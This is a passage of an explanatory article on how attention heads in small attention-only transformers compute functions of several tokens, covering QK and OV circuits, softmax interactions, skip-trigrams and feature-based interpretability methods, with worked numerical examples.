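# How attention heads in small transformers compute functions of several tokens

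## What an attention-only transformer is, and what counts as a function of several tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, digits, punctuation marks) and, at each position, predicts the next token. It alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Each attention layer is a set of attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. An attention-only transformer has attention layers but no feed-forward layers.

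Researchers build such models to understand them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied attention-only models with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96. Their aim was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Without feed-forward layers, the whole computation can be written in a few lines of algebra, which also makes the model well suited to proofs. In 2026 several groups used a one-layer version to work out how many heads a given function needs. Both lines of work have to explain how heads, which mostly move and add vectors, can make an output depend on a combination of tokens.

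### One sequence through one layer

In the sequence "1 0 ?", the question mark is an ordinary token that marks where an answer is due. The model has a table with one vector, a list of d numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the vectors for "1", "0" and "?" (the token embeddings) and adds to each a positional embedding, a vector that depends only on whether the token is first, second or third. The sums x(1), x(2) and x(3) are the initial values of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every head later adds its output.

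The model needs information about each token's position. Without it, a one-layer model would give the same answer at the question mark for "1 0 ?" and "0 1 ?", because a head's output there is a sum over the earlier tokens and a sum doesn't depend on order. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) adds position to the embedding, as this report does. Elhage and colleagues added it only just before the step that determines where a head attends, so position never entered the residual stream and no head could copy it.

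Each head has four matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. W_Q turns the residual vector at the destination, the position where the head writes, into a query. W_K turns the residual vector at each source, a position the head may read from, into a key. Queries and keys are short vectors of d_h numbers. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, d_h was typically 64 and each layer had 12 heads, so d = 768. The attention score of a source for a destination is the dot product of the destination's query and the source's key, divided by the square root of d_h to limit its size.

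The causal mask restricts a head writing at position i to positions up to and including i. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so without the mask a head could copy the next token from the input. In the example, the head at "1" reads only "1", while the head at "?" reads all three tokens.

The softmax function then turns the permitted scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. The head mixes its sources in these proportions. Written out, with both sums running over positions up to i:

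output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m))

s(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) / √d_h

Here s(i, j) is the score of source j for destination i, and a(i, j) is its weight. The index m in the denominator runs over all the sources, including j. The value W_V x(j) consists of d_h numbers computed from the source's residual vector. W_O expands the mixture of values back to d numbers so that the model can add it to the residual stream at position i. W_Q and W_K make up the head's QK circuit, and W_V and W_O make up its OV circuit.

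For example, suppose that, for the query at "?", any "1" has a score of 1.10, while "0" and "?" both score 0. Exponentiating these scores gives about 3, 1 and 1. Dividing by their total of 5 gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the "1" supplies three fifths of what the head writes.

Several heads do all this in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs to the residual stream. What remains is the unembedding, a matrix W_U that converts the final vector at a position into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A last softmax, this time over the vocabulary, turns them into probabilities for the next token. Since W_U is linear, one can apply it to each part of the sum separately:

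logits(i) = W_U x(i) + Σ W_U output(i), summed over the heads

The first term is the direct path from a token's embedding to the output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits of full-size transformers in the same way, with an added term for each feed-forward layer. If in the example a "1" read with full weight raises the logit of the answer "1" by 1, and the other two tokens don't change that logit, then the head contributes 0.6 to it. Proofs about yes-or-no functions replace the vocabulary with a simpler readout, in which the model answers yes if a weighted sum of the final vector's entries exceeds some constant.

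These formulas omit layer normalisation, which trained models also contain. Each time a layer reads from the residual stream, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Llama 2 and some other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.) Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division before the first layer causes no difficulty, because every token's embedding can be normalised in advance. The division before the unembedding matters more, because the divisor depends on the whole final vector and therefore on every token the heads have read. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not which logit is largest. The model of Viswanathan and colleagues has no layer normalisation, which keeps this complication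 out of their proofs.

### Tokens that add up and tokens that interact

The output of almost any model depends on more than one token in a weak sense. For example, a model that counts the ones in its input uses every bit, but each "1" adds the same amount whatever the other bits are. The interesting functions are those in which a token's contribution depends on the other tokens.

Statisticians call this failure an interaction. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the usual formal definition, which is that a function contains an interaction among a set of variables if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those variables. For two variables, this means that f(x, y) cannot be written as g(x) + h(y). If the variables are bits, we can check by computing f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is the effect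 of switching on one bit when the other is on, minus its effect when the other is off. The sum of two bits gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so it contains no interaction. AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, gives 1, and XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, gives −2, so both contain interactions.

Longer sequences offer less artificial examples. Suppose a model reports the largest number so far. Changing the 5 to a 6 alters the answer in "3 2 5" but not in "3 7 5", where 7 is still the largest number. Or suppose the model reports the word that followed the current word the last time it occurred. Whether an earlier word matters then depends on the word before it and the current word, so the function involves three tokens. Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this, called induction heads, in models with two layers.

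A score and a decision based on it can differ in whether they meet the definition. For bits x and y, the score x + y is additive, but answering "yes" when the score exceeds 1.5 computes AND, even though the only step before the threshold is addition. A correct AND is therefore poor evidence that any head handles tokens jointly. XOR is a stricter test because no threshold on an additive score can produce it. The final softmax in a language model is also nonlinear, so it is safer to look for interactions in the logits than in the probabilities.

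### The query-key product and the shared denominator

Elhage and colleagues proposed running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the embedding, values, output matrices and unembedding are all linear and the residual stream only adds. Layer normalisation aside, any interaction in the logits must therefore come from the attention weights. Interaction can enter the formula for these weights in two places.

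One way the effect of a source token comes to depend on the destination token is through the attention score, which multiplies a query computed from the destination by a key computed from the source. For example, a "1" that raises the logit when the sequence ends in "?" has almost no effect when it ends in "!" if the query for "!" gives the "1" a very low score.

This product lets a layer compute functions of token pairs even without a softmax. In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) analysed linear attention, which uses the raw scores directly as weights. They proved that a single layer can exactly represent any function whose output at position i is a sum, over all positions j, of f(token i, token j) times a vector that depends on token j. Here f can be any table of values over token pairs. The embeddings need as many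 dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and in general fewer are not enough. Each source token has its own term in the sum, so source tokens interact only with the destination token, not with one another.

Source tokens do interact through the denominator of the softmax. The weights must sum to 1, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. To isolate this effect, theorists hold the destination token fixed, like the question mark above, which makes the query constant and removes the first kind of interaction. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, point out that a head's contribution to the readout is then one sum divided by another, and that every term in either sum depends on at most one input bit. Viswanathan and colleagues use the same form. The bits add within each sum and interact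 only through the division.

The invented head contributes 0 to the logit for "0 0 ?" and 3/5 for "1 0 ?" or "0 1 ?". For "1 1 ?" the exponentiated scores are 3, 3 and 1, so the two ones share 6/7 of the weight and the head contributes about 0.86. Switching on the second bit therefore adds 0.60 if the first is off but only 0.26 if it is on, and the check from the previous section gives roughly −0.34. If all three tokens had equal scores, the denominator would not depend on the bits, each token would receive a third of the weight, and the contributions would be 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which is additive. So the shared denominator produces an interaction only when the head scores different tokens differently. In this example, the interaction only makes the second bit add less when the first is on, which is not enough to compute XOR.

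### Leaving out the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer would supply a third source of interaction, and an easier one to use. It multiplies the residual vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to map the result back to the residual stream. The layer moves no information between positions, but earlier attention heads have already added information from other tokens to the vector, so the activation function acts on the sum. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) traces interactions in feed-forward networks to these hidden units.

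The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example ReLU(x + y). If x and y are each −1 or 1, the result is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single unit computes AND without a threshold applied afterward. Adding a second unit, ReLU(−x − y), makes the total 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, which is the negation of XOR. An attention-only model has no such units, so it must get the same effect from its attention weights.

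Elhage and colleagues left out feed-forward layers for two reasons. Attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image-recognition networks had not faced, and studying them alone allowed a cleaner treatment. The team had also had much less success in understanding feed-forward layers, and it called the omission "a major weakness". These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention-only methods can explain less than the remaining third, because many heads in a full model exchange information with the feed-forward layers. In support of the approach, the team reported that large models also contain circuits made up mainly of attention heads, including induction heads. Rajaraman and colleagues instead wanted to measure what heads contribute separately from depth and feed-forward computation, and the restricted model allowed them exact bounds.

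Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one neuron of a feed-forward layer is equivalent to one specially built attention head, so in principle the two architectures differ less than they appear to. The head's queries, keys and values are single numbers, and a special mask lets each token read only itself and an added "bias token" whose content never changes. If the neuron's input is z, the head gives the token itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −z, so the softmax puts a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) on the token itself. The token's value is z and the bias token's value is 0, so the head outputs z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the activation function SiLU. Rescaled, the same function stays within about 0.02 of GeLU, another common activation function, and can approximate ReLU as closely as desired.

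Attention can therefore do everything a feed-forward layer with such an activation function does, given enough heads and a free choice of mask. In GPT-3, the conversion would add 49,152 heads to the 96 in each layer. The new heads take the original heads' output as input, so they have to form an extra attention layer. A one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer becomes an attention-only model with two layers, so the theorem is no reason to expect a single attention layer to match an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

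The mask is another obstacle, since ordinary attention-only models have only the causal one. Huben and Morris show that query and key weights can imitate any stricter mask with arbitrarily small error, provided that the residual stream has extra coordinates to identify each position. They estimate, however, that GPT-2 would need weights above a billion, which would interact badly with training methods that keep weights small. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't describe how the heads of any trained model behave. Huben and Morris leave open whether a model built this way could compete with a standard transformer in speed or ease of training.

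## Splitting a head into where it reads and what it writes

A head has four weight matrices, but they affect its output only in pairs. For queries and keys, this becomes visible when we write the dot product in the attention score as a matrix product. A raised T marks the transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

s(i, j) = (W_Q x(i))ᵀ (W_K x(j)) / √d_h = x(i)ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x(j) / √d_h

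The query and key matrices enter only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which Elhage and colleagues write as W_QK. The value and output matrices already stand side by side in the formula for the head's output, and W_OV is short for W_O W_V:

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · W_OV x(j)

W_QK determines the attention weights a(i, j), and so where the head reads. W_OV determines what each source adds per unit of weight. If we replaced a head's W_OV with that of another head in its layer, it would read from the same places but write something different. Both products are d × d matrices that we compute only for analysis. A running model applies the four thin matrices separately, which takes far less computation.

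### From vectors to tokens

The individual entries of W_QK and W_OV mean little, since the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. They become readable once we connect both ends to tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and let t(j) be a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for the token in position j. Leaving position aside for the moment, x(j) = W_E t(j). Substituting this into the two formulas gives two tables:

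QK table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E / √d_h

OV table = W_U W_OV W_E

Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table contains the attention score for every possible pair of source and destination tokens. The OV table contains how much each source token would change each logit if the head attended only to that token.

Putting the OV table into the sum for the logits of a one-layer model, with h numbering the heads, gives

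logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j a_h(i, j) · W_U W_OV,h W_E t(j)

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from a token to the output. The first term, the direct path, uses only the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow the current one. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term is a three-token rule, or skip-trigram, involving a source token, a destination token and an output token.

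### An example with four words

Suppose that the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "saw", and that the model has one head. The numbers below are invented. The QK table has a row for each destination and a column for each source:

| Destination | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| saw | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

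The OV table, turned so that each source has a row, gives the effect on the logit of each possible next word:

| Source | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is "the dog saw the", and the model has to predict the fifth word. The destination is the last "the", so only the first row of the QK table matters. It gives the four tokens scores of 0, 1.95, 0 and 0. Exponentiating yields about 1, 7, 1 and 1, with a total of 10, so "dog" receives a weight of 0.7 and each of the other tokens 0.1. The next step multiplies these weights by the rows of the OV table and adds the direct path for "the", which favours "cat":

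| Contribution | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| "dog", weight 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| "saw", weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Logits | −2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −1 |

Neither occurrence of "the" contributes anything. On the direct path alone, the model would give "cat" a probability of 56% and "dog" 34%. With the head, it gives "cat" 43% and "dog" 53%, because "dog" has already appeared.

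### Rank, and what the tables leave undetermined

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding. Both tables in the example have rank 2. In the QK table, for instance, the "saw" row is a scaled copy of the "the" row, and in the OV table the "saw" row is a third of the sum of the "cat" and "dog" rows. A head with d_h = 2 could therefore produce both tables. In general, neither table can have a rank above d_h, because each query, key and value has only d_h numbers.

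The models of Elhage and colleagues have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. With d_h = 64, the table's rank is at most 64, so it is the product of two matrices with 50,000 × 64 numbers each, about 6.4 million in all. A head therefore can't set the table's entries independently of one another.

The tables also leave part of the head's weights undetermined. Take any invertible d_h × d_h matrix M, and replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. The two changes cancel in the product:

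(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a lemma. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the counterpart for the other half of the head, where replacing W_V and W_O with N W_V and W_O N⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible N. When d_h is 64, M alone has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an equivalent head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that the paired products are what stays the same in a head under such changes. It also notes that when several query heads share one key and value head, any rescaling of the shared head has to suit all of those query heads at once.

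This freedom makes some comparisons between heads unreliable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) discusses published work that measures the angle between vectors inside the d_h-dimensional spaces of two different heads. Changing M in one head changes that angle without changing what the model does. The parts of the residual stream that the heads read from stay the same, so comparisons made there avoid this problem.

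*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to all the scores of one destination leaves its attention weights unchanged. The first row of the example could be 5, 6.95, 6.95 and 5, and the weights would be the same. Scores can therefore be compared within a row of the QK table, but comparing them across rows doesn't show which destination attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

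### Position, biases and layer normalisation

If the residual stream at position j starts as a token embedding plus a positional embedding p(j), each attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The OV side gains the term W_U W_OV p(j), which changes the logits depending on the source's position. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) separates these parts in a trained one-layer model whose single head attends more to larger tokens. In this model, position contributes very little to the scores. Position affects the output even less than the direct path does, and the direct path's values are about 20 times smaller than typical differences between token entries.

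Elhage and colleagues added position only to queries and keys, so their OV tables needed no correction for position. But a few heads in their one-layer models attended mainly by relative position. One attended to either the current token or the one before it, which a table of tokens alone would not show.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then depends on the distance between source and destination as well as on the two tokens, so there is a separate QK table for every distance. Rotary embeddings also restrict the choice of M, since it must still cancel after the rotations are applied. They don't restrict the choice of matrix for values and outputs, because they rotate only queries and keys.

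Many models add constants, called biases, to queries, keys and values. A query bias b_Q adds b_Q · W_K x(j) to the score before the division by √d_h, which raises some sources' scores relative to others for every destination. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a destination's scores, so the softmax cancels it. A value bias b_V adds W_O b_V to the head's output whichever sources the head reads from, because the weights sum to 1. In a one-layer model without layer normalisation, this adds a fixed vector to the logits.

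Layer normalisation is harder to remove. If the residual stream includes positional embeddings, normalising the embeddings in advance requires a separate version of each token's embedding for each position. The layer normalisation before the unembedding divides by an amount that depends on the input, so an OV entry alone doesn't give the actual change in a logit.

### Summarising a table too large to read

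Elhage and colleagues first searched the tables for their largest entries. This turned up many interesting rules but covered only a tiny fraction of 2.5 billion numbers. They also wanted a summary statistic, at least for copying, where reading a token raises that token's own logit, and they chose one based on eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. In the four-word example, "cat" plus "dog" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, because reading one unit of each adds 3 to both logits. "Cat" minus "dog" is another, with eigenvalue 1. The remaining eigenvalues are 0. When an eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in its eigenvector raise one another's logits or, if some weights are negative, form two groups that each favour their own members over the other's. We would expect a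 random matrix to have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones.

A common score for copying is the sum of the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 when all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 when all are negative, and near 0 when positive and negative ones balance. By this score, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues copied significantly, and inspecting the tables gave the same result. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the score to a one-layer model with two heads, trained to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. One head's OV circuit copies, while half of the other's eigenvalues are positive and half are complex with negative real parts.

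Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token. Suppose that reading "cat" adds 4 to the logit of "cat" and 3 to that of "dog", while reading "dog" subtracts 2 from "cat" and 1 from "dog". The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect score of 1, yet it lowers the logit of "dog" when it reads "dog". This can happen because the table's eigenvectors aren't at right angles to one another. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3, so a positive sum shows only that reading a token raises its own logit on average, with rare and common tokens counted equally.

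Elhage and colleagues describe the score as strong evidence of copying, though not proof. They also tried inspecting the diagonal directly and counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. These measures gave similar results, but none of them provides a definitive definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they found heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, a kind of copying that a token-by-token diagonal captures poorly.

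*ReDeEP* (2024) replaces the eigenvalue score with an estimate based on the diagonal sum, on the grounds that eigenvalues of large matrices take too long to compute. The sum is a crude substitute, since one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones. It is also unnecessary, because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. We can split the OV table into two factors at its narrowest point, multiply them in the opposite order, and compute the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

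Any summary of the table describes what a head would do if it attended to a token, but the head may never attend to that token in real text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) checks such a description against web text for a head in GPT-2 Small. The diagonal entries of this head's table are mostly the most negative in their columns, which is the opposite of copying. Among pairs of tokens where the head attended strongly, the source was one of the 10 tokens it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. The weights predicted the behaviour well even though the model has feed-forward layers, but the table included the first of those layers as part of the embedding.

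### Features in place of tokens

Beyond the first layer, the vector at a position contains much more than its token, so vocabulary tables describe only some of what a head reads. The factorisation still holds because W_QK and W_OV act on any vector, so the tables only need different rows and columns. Researchers often get these from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They call these directions features and label them by the text on which they are active.

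Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. If feature m has direction u_m and activity f_m(i) at position i, the residual vector is

x(i) = Σ_m f_m(i) u_m + bias + error

where the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting this into the score gives one term for each pair of a query-side feature m and a key-side feature n, namely f_m(i) · f_n(j) · u_mᵀ W_QK u_n up to scale, plus terms for the bias and error. The terms add up to the exact score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs account for most of it. For the OV half, the team computed how much of one feature's influence on a later feature passes through each head. This "head loading" is the attention weight times the two activities times the OV entry that connects the two feature directions.

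In one example, the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis with fixed attention weights had shown only that information came from the first "Sally". The new terms suggested that the heads attended there because "Sally" was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3–10% of the heads, the model named generic aunts instead.

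A second example uses the question of whether a banana is yellow. The team found "concordance heads", in which the pair yellow and banana raises the attention score, and "discordance heads", in which it lowers the score. The signs were reversed for red and banana. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one only on the query side changed the answer from yes to no. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, so the eigenvalue idea applies to matching as well as copying.

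These experiments are good evidence that the named features affect attention on those prompts. They don't fully explain the attention weights, because each weight depends on how a source's score compares with the scores of all the other sources, and the team had no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) builds a feature-by-feature QK table from the model's weights alone and applies a softmax to each row, which removes the arbitrary constant. But this softmax compares scores across every feature in the collection, whereas attention on actual text compares only the sources present in the sequence.

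A table of this kind would be hard to use if every feature interacted with every other. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) finds few strong interactions among features from a crosscoder, a multi-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder. In one piece of text, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. The paper also splits each query and key into an average and a part specific to the token. One of the resulting terms shows which sources a head favours regardless of the destination.

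*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need an autoencoder. It starts from a property that the researcher suspects a head matches between queries and keys. For each query q, it takes one key k that matches the query in this property and another that doesn't, while keeping other properties constant. It averages the matrix q kᵀ over many matching pairs and over many non-matching pairs, then subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is the part of the interaction due to the match. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent pairs of directions ordered by strength, then shows how many dimensions the property takes up and which directions carry it in queries and in keys.

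The team first tested the method on single heads that had to find the one vector in a list of 16 that shared two hidden properties with a query. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property as long as the two together needed fewer than d_h dimensions. When the team swapped the corresponding parts of two keys, all the attention moved from one source to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented the properties in shared directions, and the method no longer separated them.

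In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, the same team examined heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. In prompts about which object is in which box, some heads used both the order in which the objects appeared, which took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and the object's identity, which took up 9 or 10. Swapping both parts of the keys moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Order and identity together did not fully account for the attention scores.

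Kamath and colleagues obtain a list of feature pairs for one prompt, but someone must train the features first. Lee and colleagues obtain directions inside a head that hold across many prompts, but only for a property chosen beforehand. Their dimension counts also depend somewhat on the head's internal coordinates. The method counts how many singular values of the difference matrix make up 99% of its squared size. Replacing W_Q and W_K with an equivalent pair changes these values, and so could change the count, even though the matrix's exact rank stays the same.

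### Which half is harder to read

Most of this work concerns the QK half. Oskin (2026) argues in *Legible-by-Construction* that the OV half is more opaque. Plotting attention weights shows where a head reads, but a value is a dense list of numbers with no natural zero or scale. The freedom to choose N explains the missing scale, since the output matrix can undo any rescaling of the values. Oskin gave a conventional model with 125 million parameters the opening "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". When he translated the feed-forward layers' contributions into vocabulary, he found recognisable groups of superlatives and negative words. The attention heads promoted unrelated tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000th place.

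He then tried to build heads whose values are readable. Forcing a head's output to decode into vocabulary failed, because the head learned to write the same overall word frequencies in every context. Passing each value through a sigmoid, a function that confines it to the range from 0 to 1, and leaving the output matrix unconstrained worked better. With a training penalty that kept most values near 0, between 44% and 62% of the value coordinates varied with context and were clearly on or off most of the time. Only about half of these coordinates had a meaning that was easy to name. All the results on language quality come from one training run per design at a single model size.

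Oskin's comparison is somewhat uneven, because a plot of attention weights shows where a head reads but not why. Lee and colleagues started from that limitation, and in the banana example the interesting computation took place in the QK half. Oskin's argument also applies less to one-layer models, where a head's output goes straight to the logits and the OV table translates it into tokens exactly. In deeper models, later layers may use directions that correspond to no token, and a translation into vocabulary can miss them.

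Two recent methods break the weight matrices of those deeper models into simpler components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) finds value components labeled "names" and "female pronouns" in a head that lowers the logits of names it reads, but reports that some of the mechanisms it identifies are too broad. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds value components that aren't confined to particular heads, so several heads may carry the same information. For those components, the OV table of a single head would show only part of what the layer writes.

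## Three-token rules read from the weights, and where the reading fails

One entry from the QK table and one from the OV table together make a skip-trigram. In the four-word example, the high score of "dog" for the destination "the" and the OV entry from "dog" to itself give the rule "if 'dog' came earlier and the current word is 'the', raise the logit of 'dog'", abbreviated dog … the → dog. Elhage and colleagues adapted the name from "skip-gram", a term in earlier work on word embeddings.

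"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed in 2021 that a one-layer attention-only model can be understood as a bigram model (the direct path) plus several skip-trigram models, one for each head. The paper also claimed that one can "simply read off" the skip-trigrams from the two tables. This second claim attracted criticism because the tables leave out the softmax, which makes the effect of each rule depend on the other tokens in the sequence.

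### Rules found in trained models

To find rules, the team picked a source token and listed the destinations with the largest QK entries and the outputs with the largest OV entries. For the source "perfect" in one head, the top destinations were "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and the top outputs were "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". So if "perfect" has already appeared in the text, this head makes "perfect" and a few similar words more likely after a later "looks".

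Other rules reflect the kinds of text in the training data and the way the tokenizer splits it:

| Source | Destination | Output | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | Greek letters in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| nbsp | closing angle bracket and ampersand | nbsp | the code for a non-breaking space in HTML |
| " Ralph", with a space in front | R | alph | a name that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes it |
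| Israel | K | nes | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The first three are forms of copying, which the QK side restricts to places where the copied token is a plausible continuation. The "Ralph" rule is a little more elaborate because the tokenizer has a single token for the name with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. A head at "R" can attend back to a whole name that begins with R and predict the rest.

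### Why "keep … in mind" also produces "keep … in bay"

A head's effect on an output token is a product of two numbers. Elhage and colleagues wrote the effect of source a, destination b and output c as

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where f₁ stands for the attention and f₂ for the OV entry. No factor contains b and c together. The destination therefore affects how strongly the head reads a source, but not what the source adds to the logits once the head reads it.

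Suppose that a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and reading "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". With invented attention weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and OV entries of 4 for both outputs, the head contributes:

| Destination | Weight on "keep" | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
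| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The head supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as strongly as the real phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Changing the OV entries doesn't fix this. If they were 4 for "mind" and 1 for "bay", the head would support "mind" more strongly than "bay" after both prepositions. In any such table, the product of the two correct effects equals the product of the two wrong ones, so the wrong effects can't be zero while the correct ones are positive.

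Elhage and colleagues called these side effects bugs and found them often when they looked through the tables. They thought the model probably benefits overall, because a single head gets two useful rules along with two unlikely mistakes. They didn't measure how much the mistakes reduce prediction accuracy.

### How the rest of the model can correct the error

The direct path can remove this particular error. It depends only on the current token, so it can lower "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at":

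| Destination | Direct path: mind | Direct path: bay | Total with "keep": mind | Total with "keep": bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| at | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The correction applies whether or not "keep" has occurred, so "bay" becomes less likely after every "in". This does little harm because "bay" seldom follows "in". It would do more harm if the unwanted output often followed the destination token in other contexts.

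The model can instead use two heads, one that attends to "keep" only from "in" and another that attends to it only from "at", but this soon uses up the available heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "OV-incoherent" for rules that share a source but need different outputs after different destinations. When the small models there had to learn more of these rules than they had heads, they spread each rule over at least two heads.

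A cheaper arrangement appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), which analyses a model with two heads. Applied to "keep", it works as follows. Head 0 always reads the current token and predicts as if "keep" had occurred, so "in" raises "mind" and "at" raises "bay". Head 1 reads "keep" if it is there and writes nothing. If "keep" is missing, head 1 reads the current token and cancels what head 0 has written. At the word "in", the effects on "mind" are then:

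| Earlier text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "keep" | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| doesn't contain "keep" | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Two heads of this kind can reproduce many rules with the same source and make no errors. The trained models didn't separate the two jobs as cleanly, since each head handled some of the rules. Head 0 uses only the current token, so in a model with a direct path, that path could replace head 0 and a single head would be enough.

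Reading one entry from each table fails for this solution. The model follows the rule keep … in → mind exactly, but the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is zero in head 1, and head 0 never attends to "keep". Someone looking for large entries would find two opposite rules about "in" and "mind", and nothing that connects "keep" with "mind". "Keep" has its effect by drawing attention away from "in", which no single entry shows.

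### Competition for attention

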